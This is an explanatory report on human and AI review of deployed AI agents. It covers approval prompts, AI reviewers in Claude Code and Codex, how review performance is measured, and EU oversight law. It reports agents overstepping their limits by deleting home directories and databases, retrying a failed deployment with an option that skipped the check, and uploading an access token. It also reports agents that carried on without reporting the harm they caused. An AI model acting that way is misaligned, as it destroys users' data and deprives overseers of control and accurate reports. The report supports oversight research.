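# Human review of deployed AI systems, and how far AI can take it over

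## What a review loop is and how its performance is measured

A review loop is a step in which someone or something checks an AI system's action or output and can stop, change or reverse it. Hospitals, banks, welfare offices and software companies use review loops for the AI systems they deploy. The reviewer is traditionally a person, such as a doctor who reads a scan that a program has already graded. Some companies now give part of the checking to a second AI system. Whether that is wise depends partly on how well people and models spot mistakes, and partly on what the reviewer is expected to do.

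### A command to delete files

Coding agents are a clear example. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a browser. A language model chooses each step, a program runs it on the user's computer and returns the result to the model, and the cycle may repeat hundreds of times. In December 2025 the programmer Simon Willison (2025) posted on his blog a command that Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's coding agent, had run on someone's Mac: `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three items are folders in a software project, but the last, `~/`, is the user's entire home directory, and the command deleted most of what was on the machine.

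The user, a sandbox or an AI reviewer can control whether a command like this runs. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the agent's default settings require the user's approval for every file write and shell command. A request for a person's permission to take one action is called an approval prompt. Here the user would have had to read a routine-looking line to its last two characters to catch the problem. A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files, networks and tools an agent can reach. A sandbox around the project folder would have protected the home directory but not the three project folders, because it does not distinguish good changes from bad ones inside it. An AI reviewer is a model that checks the work or actions of another AI system. It can compare the command with what the user asked for and block a deletion that nobody requested.

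Users can also switch the checks off. Fortune (2026) described a developer who lost data after removing safety checks that should have prevented the deletion, and noted that some programmers let the agent decide more on its own to save time. In July 2026 OpenAI looked into a handful of reports that its model GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said this happened most often when the agent had full access, without a sandbox or automatic review (quoted in Willison, 2026). The model had tried to point the home-directory setting at a temporary folder and deleted the real home directory by mistake.

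Plain error of this kind is far more common than attack in public reports. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. In 130 of them, the model acted in a way that did not match what the user wanted. In 21, it followed a prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in material an agent reads, such as a web page or project file, to divert it from the user's task.

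### Human oversight and the "human in the loop"

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives a usable definition of human oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025): at least one human operator monitors the system's operation, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. The EDPS took the idea from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), which argues that the ability to intervene is essential because someone who can only watch, or whose stop button does not work, does not mitigate any risk.

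*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the more popular phrase, "human in the loop", to three origins. Aviation engineers treated the pilot as one element of a control loop, and NASA titled a volume of its 1960s series on flight control "Man in the Loop". The expectation that the person will prevent unintended harm comes from this tradition. In debates over autonomous weapons, the phrase meant a person who must authorise a consequential act. Machine-learning researchers used it for people whose labels and corrections are used to train a model. Someone who clicks "approve" on a coding agent's prompt may be filling all three roles at once, often without knowing it.

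### Before, during and after the act

Legal writing often classifies systems by the human's role. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) distinguishes a human in the loop, who takes part in the decision, from a human on the loop, who oversees the process, and from a system that runs with no human at all. For an agent that acts on files or accounts, the useful distinction is when the review happens.

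In the strict sense, a person is in the loop when an action waits for their approval. Approval is the only form of review that can prevent irreversible harm. Similarly, the EDPS ranks oversight of live systems above checks before deployment because the operator can still step in before an output takes effect. However, Zhong and colleagues point out that approval prompts show a command but not its effects. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Approval also delays the work and causes approval fatigue, a decline in attention when a person is asked to approve many, mostly harmless, actions.

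A person on the loop watches a running system and can step in, but the system does not wait for them. This can work where harm builds slowly, as when an agent runs up a bill over an afternoon. It works badly for deletions. In September 2026 Claude Code was rebuilding a test copy of a developer's project when it followed 614 folder links out of the copy and into his live files. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that it deleted about 55,550 files, including 48,218 from the working environment the developer had told it to leave alone. The deletion took less than two minutes, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. A very alert watcher might have saved most of the files. At the software company PocketOS, Information Age reported, an agent deleted the production database and its backups in nine seconds, which gave a watcher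 almost no chance to stop it. A watcher also can't count on the agent to report the harm. In cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted to the harm, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong 68% of the time.

In after-the-fact review, reviewers check all or a sample of actions that have already taken effect. They can find recurring faults, and they can restore a file if a copy survives. In the September case, the agent had also destroyed the stored versions that Git, the project's history tool, would have needed for recovery. Among the reports whose outcome Zhong and colleagues could establish, 31% of the harm was easy to repair, 29% took substantial effort, and 40% was wholly or partly irreversible. People post disasters more readily than near misses, so the share of all agent errors that cause irreversible harm is probably lower.

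Zhong and colleagues conclude from these cases that overwriting and deletion can be reviewed afterward if the file system keeps the originals until the user accepts the changes. Reading a password has to be reviewed beforehand, because once an agent or an attacker has read it, the disclosure can't be undone.

### Catching errors, authorising, answering for the result

Crootof and colleagues list nine possible roles for the human reviewer, including some that have little to do with accuracy, such as slowing a process down or protecting the dignity of the person a decision affects. When asking what a machine can take over, it helps to distinguish between catching errors, authorising a choice, and answering for the result.

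Catching errors means noticing that an action is harmful or an output is wrong. This is a detection task that doesn't require a person, and evaluators can score models and humans on it in the same way.

Authorising means deciding, with the right to do so, that an action may go ahead. Whether a deletion is acceptable can depend on what the user wanted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example from the company's internal incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of a project's code, and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine, and expertise in Git would not tell a reviewer which they meant. Anthropic also examined the dangerous actions that its AI reviewer had let through. In most of them, the reviewer had identified the danger correctly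 but misjudged whether something the user said earlier covered the action. A model can search for evidence of consent and apply rules that the user set in advance, but it cannot supply consent that the user never gave.

Answering for the result means taking the blame, explaining what happened and putting it right. According to *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of responsibility in human oversight, moral responsibility usually requires that a person's actions caused the outcome and that the person understood the situation well enough. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker link between themselves and a drone crash, than those who had one. Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, knowledge and self-control are together enough to make an overseer morally responsible. To be effective, the overseer must also want to reduce the risk.

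An AI reviewer causes outcomes by allowing or stopping actions, but it cannot pay compensation or lose a licence. When it allows a harmful action, the people who built it, deployed it or switched it on are still accountable. Replacing it with a person does not automatically solve the accountability problem. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that human review arrangements often fail for reasons outside the reviewer's control, and warns against making the reviewer a scapegoat. For example, the user who approved `python3 setup.py` is on record as approving it, but had no real idea what was in it.

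### Counting the mistakes

Only the job of catching errors is simple to measure. Suppose an agent attempts 10,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, and a reviewer blocks 8 of the harmful ones and 40 harmless ones.

| Measure | In words | As a fraction | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all actions that are harmful | harmful ÷ all | 10 ÷ 10,000 = 0.1% |
| Catch rate (recall, sensitivity) | Share of harmful actions that the reviewer stops | harmful and blocked ÷ harmful | 8 ÷ 10 = 80% |
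| Miss rate (false-negative rate) | Share of harmful actions that the reviewer lets through | harmful and allowed ÷ harmful | 2 ÷ 10 = 20% |
| False-alarm rate (false-positive rate) | Share of harmless actions that the reviewer blocks | harmless and blocked ÷ harmless | 40 ÷ 9,990 = 0.4% |

The catch rate and the miss rate always add up to one. Neither means much without the false-alarm rate, because a reviewer that blocked everything would catch every harmful action but make the agent useless. The base rate in the example is invented, but the miss rate and false-alarm rate are close to those Anthropic reported for its AI reviewer. That reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a test on 10,000 tool calls by the company's staff.

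The share of blocks that are justified depends heavily on the base rate. In the example, the reviewer blocked 48 actions and was right about 8 of them, or one in six, even though it blocks only one in 250 harmless actions. If *b* is the base rate, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of blocks that are justified is *cb* ÷ (*cb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). If the base rate rose to 1% and the catch and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about two in three blocks would be justified.

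Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of a reviewer's performance when harmful actions are rare. The reviewer in the example judged 9,958 of the 10,000 actions correctly, but a reviewer who approved everything without looking would judge 9,990 correctly and miss all 10 harmful ones.

An approval rate alone cannot show whether users review carefully. If only one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), but that figure is not enough to support the company's reading of it as a sign that many users approve by reflex. Measuring a catch rate requires knowing which actions were harmful, and the usual method is to plant some. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous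 command. The testers refused it in 143 cases, a catch rate of 13.6%, while the company's AI reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. A test with planted commands does not give a false-alarm rate, which requires harmless actions too.

All these rates count every harmful action equally, so a reviewer could have an excellent catch rate and still miss the most harmful action. When Anthropic graded real sessions, it therefore scored severity separately. The scale ran from 0 for a reversible change, such as overwriting a scratch file, to 10 for irreversible harm to a whole company, with deleting rows from a live database at 7.

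### Two standards of success

A reviewer's catch rate does not show whether adding that reviewer improved anything. That requires a comparison, and Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) give two in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. Human oversight may count as successful if the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or if they at least do no worse than the person alone.

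A pair can meet one standard and fail the other. Suppose an AI system is right in 90% of cases, a doctor working alone in 75%, and the doctor with the AI in 82%. The pair does better than the doctor alone, but the hospital would have had more correct answers by using the AI alone. Suppose instead that the AI is right in 60% of cases, the doctor in 80%, and the pair in 70%. The pair does better than the AI alone, but using the AI has made the doctor less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues saw this second pattern when they had physicians classify heart sounds with an AI whose reliability they deliberately lowered. While the AI was still 90% reliable, the physicians using it were right only 81% of the time.

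Which standard is harder to meet depends on who is better at the task. If the AI is weaker than the person, its advice may mislead them, so matching the unaided person is the harder standard. A pair can do that easily once the AI is stronger, and it becomes harder to show that the person still adds something. Both comparisons require measuring the person or the AI working alone, which ordinary use of a combined system does not do. Schlicker and colleagues had this measurement for the physicians because half of them gave their own answer before seeing the AI's.

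## Why human review is often added late in product design

### How far the claim is true

Companies rarely publish when in a product's development they designed its human review, so the claim that review comes late rests mostly on expert opinion and on inventories of what released products contain. The consultancy BCG argued in 2025 that many organisations rely on human oversight without designing it, and that adding it during implementation or just before launch is too late. BCG advises companies on such projects and gave no figures for how common the pattern is.

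*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025, using public material and correspondence with the developers. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop the agent. Four had none, although they could run on their own: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, customers could only stop all agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment. Twelve products either had no usage monitoring or only notified users when they reached a usage limit. Three command-line agents asked for approval before editing files and running commands, while four browser agents asked only before risky steps such as logins and payments.

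These counts may overstate the gap. Staufer and colleagues did not test the products, so an undocumented stop button counts as missing, and only four developers sent substantive comments on their entries. The counts also describe each product on a single date, so they don't show when a control was added. The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), had already found ample information about what agents could do and little about how developers managed their risks.

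The main evidence against the claim comes from agents that companies build for one particular job. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 agents in live or pilot use. In 68% of the surveyed systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had set the sequence of tasks in advance. For example, one agent that prepares requests for insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. These teams deliberately gave up some capability to keep control. However, Pan and colleagues recruited largely through their professional networks and studied only systems that had reached users, so they would have missed projects that failed for lack of review.

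The claim that human review is added late fits general-purpose agents better, but even they usually had some form of review. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. Four relied on frequent approval prompts at least some of the time. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that fell under a permission setting, and the researchers found no way to grant approval in advance. Users often had to choose between constant prompts and an AI reviewer whose rules they could barely see or change. So review that fits the risk of the action and the human reviewer's attention tends to arrive late.

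### Why teams leave it until later

According to Mitchell and colleagues, developers largely measure an agent's success by speed, accuracy and throughput, and treat oversight as separate from the quality of the product. In a survey by Pan and colleagues, 80% of respondents said they had built their agents to raise productivity and 72% to reduce hours of human work, but only 12% to reduce risk. A team can still take risk seriously without building an agent to reduce it. Pan and colleagues explain the gap by how long each benefit takes to measure. A team can time a task with and without the agent and have a result within days, whereas a reduction in risk shows up only after a long period of validation.

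A checkpoint's drawbacks are also much easier to see than its benefits, because users feel every interruption but a prevented accident leaves nothing to count. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions taken inside OpenAI by its coding agent, Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval. An AI reviewer judged those 720 instead and refused seven. If those seven were the only ones worth stopping, a person would have answered about 100 prompts for every useful refusal.

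Deadlines make this worse. BCG observes that properly checking an AI system's output often takes longer than the designers assumed when they set efficiency targets, which managers must still meet. It recommends including review time in the business case from the start, even if the project then no longer looks worthwhile. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. One interviewee said that with three hours to deliver a piece of work, they would have the agent generate it, test that it ran and ship it without reading any of it.

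Developers can postpone the design of review partly because someone else does the reviewing. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the burden falls almost entirely on users, whom companies tell to "double-check" results without giving them the means to do it well. Platforms on which businesses build their own agents pass on even more of the work. Staufer and colleagues found that Zapier, Salesforce and OpenAI's AgentKit generally offered safeguards as optional modules. HubSpot Breeze required approval by default when a customer set up an agent, but automatically triggered agents could run in the background without approval. Neither the platform nor the customer is well placed to design the whole review loop, because the platform cannot foresee every use and the customer cannot inspect the model. Users want better tools for reviewing agents. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57.9% asked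 for lasting logs of what the agent had done and 56.1% for finer control over what it could reach.

Some needs for review become clear only when a product is in use. In Anthropic's internal incident log, one agent uploaded an engineer's access token to a shared computing cluster. Another tried to change the structure of a live database, and a third, after a deployment failed a preliminary check, retried it with an option that skipped the check. Uploading a file or updating a database is routine in other circumstances. By August 2026, Anthropic had taught its AI reviewer to look up whether the destination of a code upload was public or private, and whether a project contained unsaved work before a command that might discard it. A list of dangerous commands written before launch would probably have missed both the risky uploads and the lost work, because the same command can be safe or harmful.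 One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues had given an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. It changed others too, without exceeding its permissions.

Legal pressure has been weak so far. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but the EU has postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028. Courts usually examine a review arrangement after it is already in use. In a 2023 case cited by BCG, the EU's Court of Justice treated credit decisions as automated because the people who nominally made them routinely relied on a computed score. It is unclear whether earlier deadlines would have changed product design. In a survey by Pan and colleagues, 38% of practitioners ranked technical performance as their top priority, 17% compliance and 3% governance, which suggests that the law had not yet influenced many teams. However,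 Anthropic and OpenAI put approval prompts in their coding agents well before any of these duties applied.

### What happened to approval prompts in coding agents

Coding agents are the best-documented case, and they started with a good deal of human review. By default, Claude Code asked the user before every file write and shell command. Codex's default mode was less strict. According to Trębacz and colleagues, it let the agent read files, edit inside a chosen folder and run local commands there, and asked the user about anything else. Many of these requests were for ordinary network calls or simple Python scripts.

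Users soon found ways around the prompts, such as allow-rules, which are settings that name commands the agent may run without asking. A narrow rule might cover a program that formats code, but a rule such as `python:*` covers every command that starts with Python, which permits nearly anything. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands as of June 2026. The company also reported that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had broad rules for interpreters such as Python. If both figures are shares of all active users, as they appear to be, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that removed most of the protection. The share of users with allow-rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

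Others switched the prompts off altogether. Anthropic reported that 62% of users had either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. That figure is a poor measure of how people usually work, because it counts one click on a harmless command the same as turning off every check. The share of interactive sessions that started in bypass mode, 25%, is a better measure. Some of those sessions may have run in a sandbox, where skipping the prompts is much safer. Three of the practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed said they paid less attention to prompts because they were working in a sandbox.

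Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was changing its default, so it had an interest in showing that prompts had failed. But OpenAI had described the same behaviour among its own staff three months earlier. Trębacz and colleagues found that some users moved to Full Access mode, which has no sandbox, and others approved commands they did not fully understand. A "sizable minority" (they gave no number) allowed every command beginning with `python`. One settings file always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which let the agent launch another copy of itself with the checks turned off.

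Users' own accounts are broadly consistent with this. Of the 107 people who answered the permission questions from Salerno and colleagues, 20.6% said they approved requests by default and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. However, 47.7% believed they read requests carefully, and 22.4% refused to give blanket permission. People tend to overrate their own diligence, so they are probably less careful than they reported.

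Users who turn off approval prompts can still oversee an agent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises Anthropic's analysis of millions of interactions. Experienced users approved actions automatically more often, but they also interrupted the agent more often when something looked wrong, a shift from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop oversight.

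The companies responded by having an AI reviewer approve most actions in the user's place. Anthropic released this as "auto mode" for Claude Code, as a research preview on 24 March 2026 and for all users on 10 July. OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April. From 14 August, auto mode was the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans, while Enterprise customers still had to opt in. In October, Anthropic announced that the default would extend to most of its Claude apps.

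Part of the new design corrects for permissions that users had granted under the old one. When a user enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends any allow-rules broad enough to run arbitrary code, because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the reviewer. It restores the rules when the user leaves the mode. Anthropic concedes that its list of such rules will always be incomplete.

The AI reviewers also removed the commercial drawback of approval prompts, which was that they slowed the agent down. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often under Auto-review. On Anthropic's business plans, users of auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests, though the people who adopted it may already have been more productive. OpenAI and Anthropic both improved their review loops when doing so made the agent faster, as one would expect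 if concern about speed had held review back. The timing alone doesn't prove this, because the models also had to become good enough to review actions.

### What could have been designed earlier

There is a reasonable case for leaving some of the design until later, because the first set of checkpoints is likely to be partly wrong. Agents can combine tools in ways nobody specified in advance, and Mitchell and colleagues point out that no one can list every sequence of actions, or every failure, before release. They therefore argue for closer supervision while the agent runs. Testing many-step behaviour thoroughly is also too expensive for most companies that deploy agents.

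A checkpoint in the wrong place may be worse than none, because people learn to click through it. When users are asked for approval seems to matter a great deal. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve nearly every permission prompt but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Some of that difference must come from plans having more in them to disagree with. Still, users have opinions about plans, but often not about shell commands.

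Asking users to decide everything in advance has not worked well either. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested whether people without a professional software background could write plain-language rules about consequences such as spending, sending and deleting. The 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions, some of which went beyond what the user had requested. Salerno and colleagues report that the rules blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the decision to an AI reviewer. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", which postponed the decision until the agent was running, and they then approved most of the overreaching actions.

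A company in early 2026 also could not simply adopt a finished design from research. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and looked for three properties: little work for the user, precisely defined rules, and enforcement that does not depend on a model's judgement. None fully achieved all three. Most also overlooked letting users change their permissions over time, which the commercial agents already allowed.

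These arguments justify a badly placed prompt more readily than a missing stop button. Developers can build a way to halt the agent, a log of its actions and a way to restore deleted files without predicting particular failures, because these are useful whatever goes wrong. The unpredictability of agents therefore doesn't justify the lack of a documented stop control in four autonomous products in the AI Agent Index.

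Working developers also set some limits early. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. All 17 saw a need to constrain the agent, and much of what they described doing came before it had written any code. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Another kept a file of base instructions in the project and considered it the most important asset in the setup.

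Developers did more of the work during planning. They drafted a design with the agent, questioned its choices and split the job into small pieces that they could test separately. When the agent kept misunderstanding the task, one developer wrote the crucial lines of code and left it to fill in the rest. Another had learned to plan this way after an agent working unattended settled an important technical question one way in one part of the project and, hours later, a different way in another, producing what the developer called a "hodgepodge".

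This preparation seems to have saved effort later. The developers rarely watched an agent while it ran, and Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that small, simple tasks made watching unnecessary. When developers caught an agent going wrong partway through, their corrections often failed. One developer would stop the agent, rewrite the instructions and start again, which is a strong reason to get the instructions right beforehand.

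The interviews therefore count against the idea that review has to wait for failures to appear. A ban on deleting certain files works even if nobody knows why an agent might try to delete them. The interviews also support part of the defence, because developers based their controls on failures they had imagined or already met, and a deny list grows as its owner runs into problems. Dhanorkar and colleagues did not measure how many errors the early controls prevented. Their participants were heavy users at well-resourced companies who gave their agents fairly small tasks, so the same habits may not be enough for an agent left running for hours.

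Even in this group, early control was uneven. One developer had never changed the default settings. Another used an agent that a different team had set up, and had no say in which model it ran on. Several felt they had little influence over an agent once it started, and one noted that it sometimes ignored instructions and strayed from the task. A year later, 50.5% of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues said they set limits in advance, while 69.2% said they interrupted or redirected agents during the work. The second figure is hard to reconcile with the earlier interviews. Tasks may have grown longer, or people may say they step in more often than they do.

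Planning can also weaken the review that follows. Several developers in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues treated the agreed plan as an accurate account of what the agent did, because reading a plan takes far less effort than reading code. One looked only at the plan and the end result and did not care what happened in between. If the agent departs from the plan but the result looks right, a reviewer who works this way may not notice that the agent did something other than what they approved.

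## The case for keeping people in the loop

Supporters of human review often admit that it goes badly. The EDPS, which regards it as an important safeguard, lists a dozen mistaken assumptions about it, such as that an operator will know when to step in. Supporters hold that where an AI system can seriously affect someone, a person should have the power and the means to change what it does. They think organisations should fix careless review instead of dropping it.

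Keeping people in the loop has wide official support. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) covers 41 policy documents, including bills, laws and court rulings. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by automated means, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human input. Canada's rules for federal agencies, for instance, require a human to make the final decision when the likely impact is high.

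In November 2026 the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. One is that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in, which would put them on the loop. The others cover openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. Burnham's main worry was AI that improves itself without human direction, so the statement doesn't settle whether a person must approve an agent's commands or a decision to refuse a loan.

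### Cases that nobody planned for

The most familiar argument for human review is that a person can notice problems that no rule or test covered. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, observes that nobody can program an automated system for every possible event, and that most accidents involve a combination of circumstances nobody anticipated. A self-driving car, for example, may rely on road markings that have worn away or been altered. The EDPS adds that a system may keep operating even when it registers high uncertainty, unless its designers gave it a way to hand the case over. Without one, someone outside the system has to notice that it can't handle the case.

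One of the EDPS's examples is a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky. The crash is good evidence that sensors can fail in unusual conditions, but not that people catch those failures, since the driver did not prevent the crash either.

In public administration, the same argument is about discretion. Judges, teachers and social workers apply general policies to individuals, and Green describes the tension in their work between treating everyone alike and responding to each person's circumstances. An automated check on welfare claims may have no category for someone whose income records conflict with what they declared, or who has no documents to prove hardship, whereas a caseworker can ask them what happened.

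This argument is weaker against today's AI reviewers than against the scoring tools Green had in mind, which followed predetermined rules and could not adapt to new situations. A language model can read an explanation or a script that its developers never saw. Both a model and a person may still misjudge an unfamiliar case, so the argument depends on people being good at catching errors. Green concluded that the vast majority of research suggests they are not.

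### Arguments that survive a more accurate machine

If an AI reviewer caught every error a person would catch, and more, unforeseen cases would no longer be a reason to keep the person. Supporters of human review would still have three other arguments.

One reason to keep people in the loop is that someone must be answerable, and Elish accepts that a machine cannot be answerable in the way a person can. Aviation has worked on this principle for decades. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority over it, even though on many flights the autopilot is in control for far longer than the pilot. Under a rule like this, the public knows whom to hold responsible, and the pilot has a reason to take care.

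To be fairly held answerable for an AI system, a person needs enough control and knowledge. They don't need to be better than the system at spotting faults, or to approve its every action. The executive who chose to deploy the system can answer for its results, and usually had more say over them than the employee who clicked "approve". Answerability is therefore a much stronger argument for putting a named person in charge of a system than for requiring approval prompts.

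Another argument is that people affected by a decision deserve a hearing from someone with the authority to change it. A rejected applicant may know that a debt in the file was repaid, or that it belongs to someone else with the same name. Hearing such a case takes less vigilance than monitoring a stream of automated decisions, because the applicant points to the suspected error. The reviewer has to listen, investigate and, if the applicant is right, reverse the result. Even a reviewer who misses many errors in routine cases might do this well.

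Some supporters would want the hearing even if it never improved accuracy. Green cites research in which people found decisions by algorithms less fair than human ones, and found it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm. Those attitudes may change as people get used to AI, but Green also draws on a philosophical claim that doesn't depend on them, which is that decisions involving ethical and contextual analysis require human judgment to do justice to the individual. However, Green doubts that the right to a later human review gives much protection in practice, because the harm has already happened, the person harmed has to complain, and many people lack the knowledge or means to do so.

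The last argument is about who should have the authority to decide. An algorithm may predict better than a judge whether a defendant will be arrested again before trial, but its prediction can't settle how high that risk must be to justify jailing someone who hasn't been convicted. That is a choice about whose safety and whose liberty to put at risk, and on this view it belongs to people and their institutions. Burnham made a similar claim at the national level when he said that elected governments must shape AI's future.

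People can exercise this authority in advance. A legislature can ban a use of AI, a hospital can decide how many false alarms it will tolerate, and a developer can list files that an agent must never delete. Case-by-case approval is necessary only where nobody can state the choice beforehand. Green thinks this is common in government, where officials weigh vague and conflicting goals in situations that are hard to classify.

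People can also lose this authority without noticing. In simulated cases that Green reviewed, risk scores led judges, law students and laypeople to give risk more weight relative to other considerations. So a judge who is free to reject the score may already have adopted the algorithm's emphasis on risk.

### What EU law requires

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act sets out rules for human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A coding agent doing ordinary software work would usually not count as high-risk.

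Paragraph 1 requires developers to design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that "natural persons" (human beings, as opposed to companies) can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, the purpose of this oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially risks that remain after the Act's other requirements have been applied. This covers both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse.

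Paragraph 3 requires the measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, can build them in, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable the overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions
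- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely with a stop button or similar procedure.

Paragraph 5 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule if they consider it disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match can lead to someone being detained.

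Only paragraph 5 of Article 14 strictly puts people in the loop. The rest of the article requires that a person can intervene, but not that they approve each output. *Article 26* also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of them were due to start. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties will apply to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration from 2 December 2027, and to AI embedded in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The amendment postponed Article 14 but did not change its wording.

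Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It excepts decisions that are necessary for a contract, that EU or national law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

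The obvious way around Article 22 is to have an employee sign off on the machine's output. The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed a version of this in *Case C‑634/21* (2023), its first ruling on the article. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that its clients made the actual decisions.

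The Court of Justice held that producing the score was an automated decision, because it played a "determining role" in the granting of credit. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to give the applicant an explanation, and the bank generally would not have the information to give one. The judges also read Article 22 as a general prohibition, so people do not have to invoke it individually.

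The ruling leaves open how heavily a bank may rely on a score before the score counts as the decision. European data protection authorities have said that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and Green notes that some guidance treats very frequent agreement with the algorithm as a sign that the decision is in effect automated. The rate of agreement is a poor test on its own, as is the approval rate for a coding agent's prompts.

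### Whether an AI reviewer could meet these duties

As both laws are worded, an AI reviewer could do much of the work of oversight but could not serve as the overseer. Courts have not yet applied Article 14, so this reading is untested.

| Duty | Who must carry it out | What an AI reviewer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Oversee a high-risk system (AI Act, Articles 14 and 26) | Natural persons with competence, training, authority and support | Watch for anomalies, explain outputs, block actions, alert the overseer |
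| Confirm a biometric match (AI Act, Article 14(5)) | At least two natural persons, unless the law waives the rule | Add a further check, but not replace either person |
| Keep a significant decision from being "solely" automated (GDPR, Article 22(1)) | A person with a real part in the decision | Nothing, because a second model is still automated processing |
| Provide human intervention when someone asks (GDPR, Article 22(3)) | A person acting for the organisation | Collect records and draft an explanation |

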